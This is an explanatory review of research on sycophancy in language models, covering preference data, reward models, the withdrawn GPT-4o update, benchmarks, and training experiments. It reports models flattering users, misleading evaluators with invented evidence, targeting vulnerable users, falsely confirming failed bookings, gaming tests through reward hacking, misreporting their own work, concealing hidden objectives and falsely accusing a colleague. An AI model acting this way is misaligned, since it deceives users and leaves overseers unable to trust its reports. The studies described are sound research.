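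Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined ordinary comparisons between pairs of replies in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had made the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of an open website, and Community Alignment choices by people in five countries. An AI judge rated how agreeable each reply was and assessed whether the user's claim was correct. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

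| Claim in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Incorrect moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement involved correct claims, where agreement is the right response. Community Alignment's raters often preferred resistance when agreement would have been inappropriate, most clearly for unsupported claims that users made about themselves (−7.7). These results are evidence against the view that people generally reward flattery.

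Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its voters judge replies to their own messages, and they strongly favoured agreement with incorrect moral and interpersonal claims, as the author-coupling conjecture predicts. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including the topics, the instructions and the models that wrote the replies, and HH-RLHF has the larger gap across all claims. A proper test of the conjecture would need both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters to judge the same replies.

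Raters may also reward a reply's style more than its agreement with a claim. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) studied requests for personal advice, which often have no correct answer. In existing preference datasets, the preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) rewrote replies to 100 opinionated questions so that each pair differed mainly in how much it flattered the user. People chose the flattering version about half the time, so on average they had no preference for or against flattery.

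Ordinary quality control may miss a bias that raters share. Developers often look for unreliable labels by checking whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can push many raters in the same direction, so that they agree on the biased label.

### Reward models and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the mathematics set AQuA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies by giving a model different instructions, then scored them with three reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

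On about 30% to 40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the user's error had a higher average score than replies that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

They next split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to replies from a separate model, a version of Llama 3 that had learned only from example answers. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original. The best-of-N result gives the theory some support, because the gap measured on one model's replies predicted how sycophancy changed in another's. But the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the replies, so the result doesn't show where the bias came from.

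The gap may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably produced more confident and encouraging replies, and the experiment did not control for length or tone. Some prompts are also poor examples of false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests that it is blue.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoided one of these difficulties by using only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, five reward models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. One of the strongest, based on Llama 3.1, did so in 31%. These errors don't come from a failure to recognize the correct answer, since the same model had scored it highest without the user's suggestion.

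A reward model can also introduce errors that the raters didn't make. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many correct claims may learn to associate agreement with reward in general, and so reward agreement with incorrect claims too. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose flattering replies about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's in about 41% of pairs.

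General-purpose language models acting as judges favored flattery much more than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, which they argue could avoid inheriting human biases. But if newer judges have a bias similar to that of the models tested, replacing human raters with AI would make sycophancy worse.

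Written rules against sycophancy don't necessarily remove the bias toward it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores replies on separate rubric items and learns a weight for each. Its training comparisons came from Gemma, an open model from Google, which judged replies under the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model still learned a positive weight for it. The developers could see this weight and change it. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on kinds of text left out of training.

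A judge's rubric can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model on the scores. Training with rubrics that emphasised a value produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with rubrics that suppressed it. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

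### A minimal penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to stop amplification by subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The corrected reward is r(x, y) − λA(x, y), with

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing replies and m₀ the average over its correcting replies. In the worked example, m₁/m₀ is e and β is 2, so the penalty is 0.5. Agreeing replies then score the same as corrections, and the rate stays at 30%. If the reward model already favours correction, the penalty is zero.

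They prove that the penalty makes the smallest sufficient change. Among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base policy does, it gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The relative probabilities of any two agreeing replies, or of any two corrections, are the same as under ordinary training. The penalty does not reduce the agreement already present in the base policy.

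A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. They didn't train a model with either version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The harder problem is deciding when to apply the penalty. Developers need to detect agreement even when a reply expresses it through selective emphasis, and to know that the user's belief is false. A penalty on all agreement would also penalise a model for confirming true beliefs. Fein and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to remove the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with the user. The same technique had reduced biases involving length and expressions of uncertainty, but they couldn't use it to reduce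 support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for their right ones or causing other problems.

The penalty is most useful for familiar misconceptions, where developers have the answer and ordinary raters may not.

### Agreement already present before preference training

The theory describes how one stage of training changes a model's rate of agreement, but much of that agreement may come from earlier stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* traced sycophancy through the training of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). It compared each model before and after preference training on three benchmarks, making nine comparisons in all. Sycophancy rose in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and fell or stayed the same in the rest. The average change across all nine was only about a quarter of a percentage point.

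By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, the models were on average about as sycophantic as their final versions. The fine-tuning data contained 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data, and the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy all came from the fine-tuning stage.

These results are compatible with the theorem, which allows preference training to raise or lower agreement depending on the scores. Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to select replies from an earlier model reduced others. In all three families of open models, the chosen replies in the preference data were more strongly associated with sycophancy than the rejected ones, but this bias wasn't the main source of the behaviour.

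Human preferences might still have contributed indirectly. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other AI models that had already been through preference training, so a small model could learn flattery by imitating a larger one that raters had rewarded for it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that even training on comparisons unrelated to flattery can make a model more willing to abandon correct answers when a user objects, depending on which teacher model supplied the data. A model may therefore be sycophantic even if its own raters never rewarded agreement.

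## Sycophancy in deployed AI systems

It is easier to trace where sycophancy comes from in small open models, but most people talk to larger models whose developers publish much less about their training. OpenAI did, however, publish two explanations of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday, 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

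In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its second account, on 2 May, explained that the update had combined several training changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

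A modest change in the mix of training signals could make training favour flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs data scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If thumbs data has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery earns more when 0.6w > 0.2(1 − w), which is when w exceeds 0.25. Raising the weight of thumbs data from 20% to 30% would therefore switch training from favouring the candid reply to favouring the flattering one, even though neither signal had changed.

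The two accounts differ slightly on how new the thumbs data was. The first describes it as an ordinary part of teaching models how to behave, while the second says the update introduced it as an extra reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought this was the first time it had been used as an additional reward and that including it at all was risky.

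OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those used in release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it.

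The episode is good evidence that released models can become more flattering when developers change what they reward. It fits Cotra's premise that training reinforces whatever raters mistakenly approve, and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged such flattery. The episode is weaker evidence about goals, because reinforcement can make a model agree more often without giving it any goal. OpenAI says the new system prompt removed much of the harm, which suggests the behaviour was not deeply fixed. But a model whose goal was approval might also have stopped flattering users when its developer told it to.

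### Before and after feedback training

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy by giving models a short biography of a user, including the user's beliefs, then a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models sided with the user more often. Pretrained models that had received no human feedback did so about as much as models trained with RLHF, so feedback hadn't created the tendency or removed it. Later papers sometimes report only part of this result. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), for example, cites the work as showing that RLHF can amplify sycophancy.

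*Don't Blame The Preferences* repeated the test and ran two newer ones on three open models at each stage of their training. In SycEval, a model answers mathematical and medical questions, and another model then disputes its answers in four increasingly elaborate ways, from a simple objection to a citation. ELEPHANT tests the personal advice that models give. The ranges below cover the three models.

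| Test | What counts as sycophantic | After pretraining | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Siding with the user's stated view (50% is neutral) | 71–72% | 92–94% |
| SycEval | Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 59–78% | 43–68% |
| ELEPHANT | Average of four measures of validation, indirectness and accepted framing | 41–53% | 74–87% |

These are high rates for models in use in 2026, though all three models are small. The effect of training as a whole also differed between tests. The final models gave up correct answers less often than the pretrained ones in all three families, but they sided with users' opinions more often. Pretrained models sometimes produce garbled replies, so their scores are less reliable than those of the other models.

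The model families began siding with users more at different stages of training. SmolLM3's increase came mostly in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Tülu 3's came mostly in fine-tuning, although preference training added another seven points. OLMo 3's largest increase, nearly 12 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Raters don't supply those rewards, so their liking for agreement isn't an obvious cause. A rise during reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has been learning to please people.

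### Advice with no right answer

Cheng and colleagues built ELEPHANT for requests that have no correct answer and state no opinion for the model to copy. It uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect face by affirming the person or by avoiding anything that would correct or impose on them.

Their first dataset contains 3,027 requests for advice, each with a reply written by a person. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its judgments matched those of three human annotators more than 83% of the time. On average, eight models from 2024 and early 2025 offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies, compared with 22% for people. The models used indirect language in 87% of replies (people 20%) and suggested only ways of coping that would leave the situation unchanged in 53% (people 17%). The smallest difference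 was in accepting the user's framing, which the models did in 90% of replies and people did in 60%.

The second dataset comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The forum's top comment blamed the poster, but GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, they excused an average of 44% of the people the forum had blamed. Rates ranged from 18% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 65% for a small Llama model.

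A low rate on this test isn't always a sign of good judgment. Gemini also blamed 47% of the people the forum had cleared. GPT-4o excused 52% of the people the forum had blamed, but it blamed only 5% of those the forum had cleared, and it agreed with the forum more often overall (72%, against 68% for Gemini). The forum's verdicts are an imperfect standard, since strangers on Reddit may be harsher or more lenient than friends would be.

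A later part of ELEPHANT addresses some of these difficulties by presenting the same conflict from both sides. If a model clears each party when given that party's account, its verdict favors the speaker regardless of who is right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 such pairs and 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed to compare models in their chat interfaces with the same models accessed directly by software. The results differed, so a rate measured in one setting may not hold in the other.

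Unlike Perez and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and sycophancy. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters gave about equally sycophantic advice. Cheng and colleagues suspected that differences in training after pretraining mattered more than size.

### One trait or several

Models that are sycophantic in one way are not always sycophantic in others. GPT-4o had some of the highest rates in the advice test and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, but an earlier study using SycEval found the opposite order when it measured how often models gave in to objections. A sycophancy score from only one kind of test can therefore be misleading.

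Experiments on models' internal activity have had similar results. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. For each behaviour, they averaged a model's internal activity with and without it, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to the model's activity strengthened the behaviour, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Each behaviour had its own direction, and the researchers could change one behaviour without affecting the others, across several model families and sizes. They could reduce sycophantic agreement without making the model less willing to agree when the user was right, which Fein and colleagues had been unable to do in reward models.

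In at least some models, mirroring a user's opinion and endorsing a user's mistake seem to share some internal mechanisms, even if praise is separate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports an experiment that took a direction from the biography test, where models only choose between two answers, and applied it to open-ended replies to 20 users with plausible but misguided beliefs. An AI judge scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised the average score from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but barely changed it for OLMo 3. Subtracting the direction lowered the scores of all three models by 5 to 11 points.

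None of this rules out approval as a goal. A person who wants to be liked may praise one acquaintance and agree with another, even though these are different skills. But if someone can increase a model's praise without affecting its agreement, praise by itself is weak evidence of a general motive behind both.

### Why a model might agree

At least five explanations could account for these observations, and more than one may be true of the same model.

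The simplest explanation is imitation. If models agree because they learned from text in which people agree, pretrained models should already be sycophantic, and further training should make them more or less so depending on the examples it uses. The biography test supports this, because a document that opens with someone's political views is likely to continue with similar ones. Imitation of ordinary human writing explains the advice results much less well, since the people in that study were much less flattering than the models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, pretraining text also activated the sycophancy direction less than the data from any later stage. The fine-tuning sets that activated it most were often written around personas and full of words such as "glad" and "pleased", so models may be imitating a cheerful assistant more than people in general.

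A model may also change its answer because it is unsure. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's objection may be real evidence, so a model that changes its mind could be reasoning well. Suppose that users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. A model that is 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its answer. After an objection the odds fall to 3 to 1, and it should keep the answer. A model that is only 60% confident goes from 3 to 2 in favour to 1 to 2 against, and it should switch. If this explanation is right, models will give in mostly where they were unsure, and more readily to an expert or a good argument. SycEval's later objections include justifications and citations, so some of the switches it counts may be reasonable responses to misleading evidence. But uncertainty doesn't explain why a model would praise mediocre work, or tell both parties to the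 same quarrel that they aren't at fault.

A model may also agree because it interprets the user's message as a request for agreement. Someone who writes "I think the answer is B" could be correcting the model, and someone who describes a painful break-up may want comfort more than a verdict. If this explains the agreement, a clear request for criticism should end it. Cheng and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that asked for direct advice, even if it was critical. GPT-4o then excused 41% of the people whom the forum had blamed, down from 52%, so misreading the request explains at most part of its leniency. The smallest Llama model excused 28%, down from 65%, but it also blamed 61% of the innocent, up from 21%. Its overall accuracy fell slightly, so the instruction made it more critical but no better at telling who was at fault.

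Deference to instructions can produce false statements in newer models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a system prompt's instruction to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. The model can make such a statement because the operator requested it, without seeking anyone's approval.

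Sycophancy could instead be a **learned habit**, in which certain cues trigger agreement because agreement after those cues earned reward or appeared in the examples. Such a habit should appear in some situations and not others, depend on wording that has no bearing on the merits, and persist with an audience that dislikes it. The differences between tests fit this well. One pattern in the Reddit results also fits. Models were more likely than average to recognise that a writer was in the wrong if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to miss it if the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The forum's own verdicts had the same bias, and the models exaggerated it. Someone trying to please each writer would have no obvious reason to do that.

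If a model's goal is approval, its behaviour should depend on what it believes about the people judging it. It should flatter a rater who enjoys flattery and criticise one who admires bluntness, even when the rest of the request is worded the same. It should also find new ways to please when the old ones stop working, and take more liberties where nobody can check. A model that only follows instructions would also become blunter when a user asked for bluntness, so the Reddit experiment can't distinguish it from a model that seeks approval. The benchmarks described here vary what the user says but not what the model believes about its raters. They help measure how often models flatter people, but a high score on any of them is compatible with all five explanations.

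### What falling rates mean

Newer models are generally less sycophantic, at least on their developers' own measures. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a third-party check of AI companies' claims, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. The scores came from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model holds conversations with another and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. "Wet blanket" replies, which err in the opposite direction, became slightly more common.

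Tests from outside the companies also show the trend. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of longer conversations, found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o when both were tested through the chat interface. The newer model still behaved badly at substantial rates, and conversations with nearly the same average score could develop very differently from one turn to the next. When researchers repeated a test of one version through direct software access two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A published rate can therefore go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

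The decline may mean that candour is fairly easy to instil once developers try. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process before April 2025, and promised to add one afterwards. If flattery persisted mainly because nobody was measuring it, the high rates in earlier models are weak evidence of which goals training tends to produce. The decline is also hard to reconcile with the idea that human feedback inevitably makes models more flattering.

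But an approval-seeking model would also have become more candid once raters and AI judges began to penalise flattery. So would a model that had learned a set of separate habits, since training can weaken one habit and strengthen another. A fall in the measured rate of sycophancy shows that the model's behaviour responds to what developers reward, which everyone in this debate already expects.

The two readings differ more over kinds of flattery that developers haven't yet thought to penalise. If training has made a model care about accurate and useful answers, learning not to endorse factual errors should also make it more candid about a user's business plan or family quarrel. If the model has learned only what its graders dislike, the improvement should stop near the cases they check. The slight rise in wet-blanket replies is a small warning, because better judgment would make a model disagree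 more only when the user was wrong. To tell which reading is right, researchers need to report both kinds of error, as the Reddit test does, and test models on forms of sycophancy left out of training.

When a model makes its own work look better than it is, that behaviour is closer to approval-seeking than agreement about politics is. During training, Anthropic uses a classifier to check for final reports that contradict what the model did. On a set of tasks shared by several models, it found such reports in 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher, and neither figure includes reports that fooled the user and that the classifier missed.

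Low scores are also harder to interpret if a model knows it is being tested. Anthropic's examination of internal activity in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The transcripts cover many kinds of behaviour besides sycophancy, and a model that suspects a test may become more careful, less careful or more explicit about its doubts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

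## Experiments that train models on feedback they can exploit

Developers rarely publish enough about commercial models for outsiders to tell which feedback produced which behaviour. In an experiment, researchers can choose the flaw in the feedback, train another model on sound feedback for comparison, and test both on tasks outside the training set. But they often start with a prompt, a set of documents or a scoring rule that makes exploitation likely. Even if such an experiment shows that training can produce a behaviour, it may not show that training does so easily.

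### Convincing raters without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for misleading behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The grader was either a reward model built for this task or one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write programs, and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to imitate people in a pilot study who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

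The team then paid 45 people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program. The evaluators' approval rose in all three experiments, while the correctness of the outputs barely changed. The last two columns cover only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and grader | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
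|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the later outputs. But arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence that people found convincing. The programs had become harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the flawed graders rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

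The passage results are weaker evidence than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the model learned to pick the same answer letter almost every time and argue for it.

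Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model, and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. With Llama 3.1 and shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so some of the original result came from other features of the set-up. They corrected only this one experiment and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

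Wen told Chandna and colleagues that judges in an earlier project had also worked without seeing the full story. They answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument. Either way, the original model could seldom earn reward by being right, so the experiment hardly tested honesty against persuasion. The programming result is less affected. The model saw about a third of the problems with their endings cut off, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain it to measure the effect.

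### Telling users apart

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from user ratings. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. Others wanted the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the habits and falsely telling users that their bookings had gone through. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved much worse after this training.

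In a further experiment, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage those vulnerable users while giving the rest appropriate advice. If encouragement raised a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 and lowered anyone else's by 0.5, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48, while encouraging only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.01. The model learned to do this even though the gain was small. In most runs, background notes hinted that the user was gullible or dependent, but the model also learned to target vulnerable users without that hint.

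A model that adapts to its audience behaves more like an approval-seeker than one that flatters everybody. But the training data included both kinds of user, so the model could have learned a separate habit for each. The bad behaviour carried over to new topics and often to other scenarios, but scores on standard sycophancy tests hardly changed. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out private reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

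Attempts to prevent the behaviour gave mixed results. In the therapy scenario, safety examples made little difference even when they made up 75% of the data. A filter that discarded harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Cotra had predicted that punishment would teach models to prefer deceptions that are harder to catch.

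A model's starting habits can protect it more against learning harmful behavior when training compares replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues trained on the best- and worst-rated replies from many conversations, so a rare harmful reply could have a large influence. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) instead compared five replies to each message, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the earlier scenarios, and made half of the users vulnerable.

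Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy scenario (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in the advice and politics scenarios (+0.81 and +0.72). A therapy reply could earn a high rating without encouraging harm, for example by asking the user questions, and larger models tended to find such replies. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training behaved about as badly in the therapy scenario as the smallest chat models, so Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the larger models' restraint to safety training rather than size.

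In the advice scenario, the model had to infer from a user's writing style whether the user wanted validation. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and exploitation. The results resembled those of the therapy scenario only when the researchers also removed the differences in style. Cotra's argument implies that models better at reading their raters will exploit them more. That happened here except when a safe reply scored about as well as an exploitative one and earlier training had made the safe reply more likely.

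### From known flaws to new ones

A model with a set of narrow habits should exploit only the kinds of flaw that training has rewarded it for exploiting, while a reward-seeker should also exploit new ones. Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested for this by training a model on a planned series of tasks with easily found exploits, including flattery. Eshuijs and colleagues report that the model sometimes went on to tamper with its own reward, which it had never practised, and that standard safety training didn't prevent this. In Turner's figures from this line of work, the tampering was very rare. Wen and colleagues also object that the rewards were designed to lead the model towards known kinds of misbehaviour.

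*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) found a much stronger effect after telling a model what its grader rewarded. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary decimal places or for replies that end with a film recommendation. They then generated several replies to each prompt, counted how many biases each reply exploited, and trained the model to prefer the replies that exploited the most over those that exploited the fewest.

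The researchers left five biases out of this second stage, removing every example in which one of them could apply. The model still exploited those five more often after training, although it had encountered them only in the documents. Training on high-scoring replies alone, without the comparisons, did not have this effect. One internal feature of the model was active both when it exploited several different biases and when it read the documents describing them.

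This is good evidence that a model can learn to act on beliefs about a grader, including in ways that training didn't reward. It is not evidence that the model aims to please people. In one conversation, the model attributed its odd habits to biases in reward models and added that people didn't share those preferences. The experiment also doesn't show that training easily produces a goal of satisfying the grader, since the documents supplied the idea and special prompts produced replies that already exploited the biases. A final stage taught the model to conceal what it was doing, and automated questioning then almost never got it to admit this.

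### Cheating that spreads and cheating that doesn't

The models in these experiments went on to exploit new flaws. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that learning to cheat could also lead to quite different misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They described exploits to an Anthropic model, either in its prompt or in earlier training documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training programme. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

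Replications on other models have given uneven results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS models on programming tasks with three known exploits, and trained the same models with the exploits disabled for comparison. The models cheated consistently when the prompt described the exploits, even though it also asked them not to use them. Wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one test, the model acted as a trading assistant that could get its own role expanded by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the rules. OLMo models that had learned to cheat from documents made the accusation at rates from 15% to 65%, but misbehaviour on most other tests was much less common.

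*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports clearer results with Llama 3.3 70B. The experiments used 103 coding problems with incorrect test cases, and the prompt described the available exploits. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misalignment scores rose as the cheating began, and models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

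Framing a colleague wouldn't earn approval from raters or pass a coding test, so this kind of spread doesn't suggest that approval or reward has become the goal. The model may instead have learned that it is the sort of character that breaks rules. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found the opposite pattern, with more pursuit of reward but no sign of a generally bad character. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks without describing the exploits. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so.

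The trained models also cheated more often than the originals on several kinds of task that they hadn't practised. On the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, however, their scores stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. In a maze task, the models exploited the scoring rule when they found the file containing it, but they seldom looked for the file. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general drive for reward. They acknowledge that longer training or more varied tasks might have produced such a drive, since nearly all of the tasks involved software.

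### Giving a model permission to cheat

In inoculation prompting, developers request or permit the unwanted behaviour during training, then use an ordinary prompt afterwards. This is meant to change what a model learns from a rewarded act without changing the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model trained this way still cheated on coding tasks but didn't become misaligned more widely. They also prevented the wider misalignment in two other ways, by stopping the cheating itself and by giving the model more varied safety training.

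Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect of inoculation in their own setting. Models that had permission to cheat exploited the tests but scored about the same on wider misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward and the cheating were the same with and without permission, so neither can explain the difference in what the models learned. But Golechha and colleagues tried several inoculation prompts on a small OLMo model and found no clear benefit. On two tests, the inoculated versions were the most misaligned.

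The technique can also reduce cheating itself when a model learns from examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct solutions than one trained without the request. With two of the four requests tested, it also wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. The bad examples still taught it to write valid code and follow instructions.

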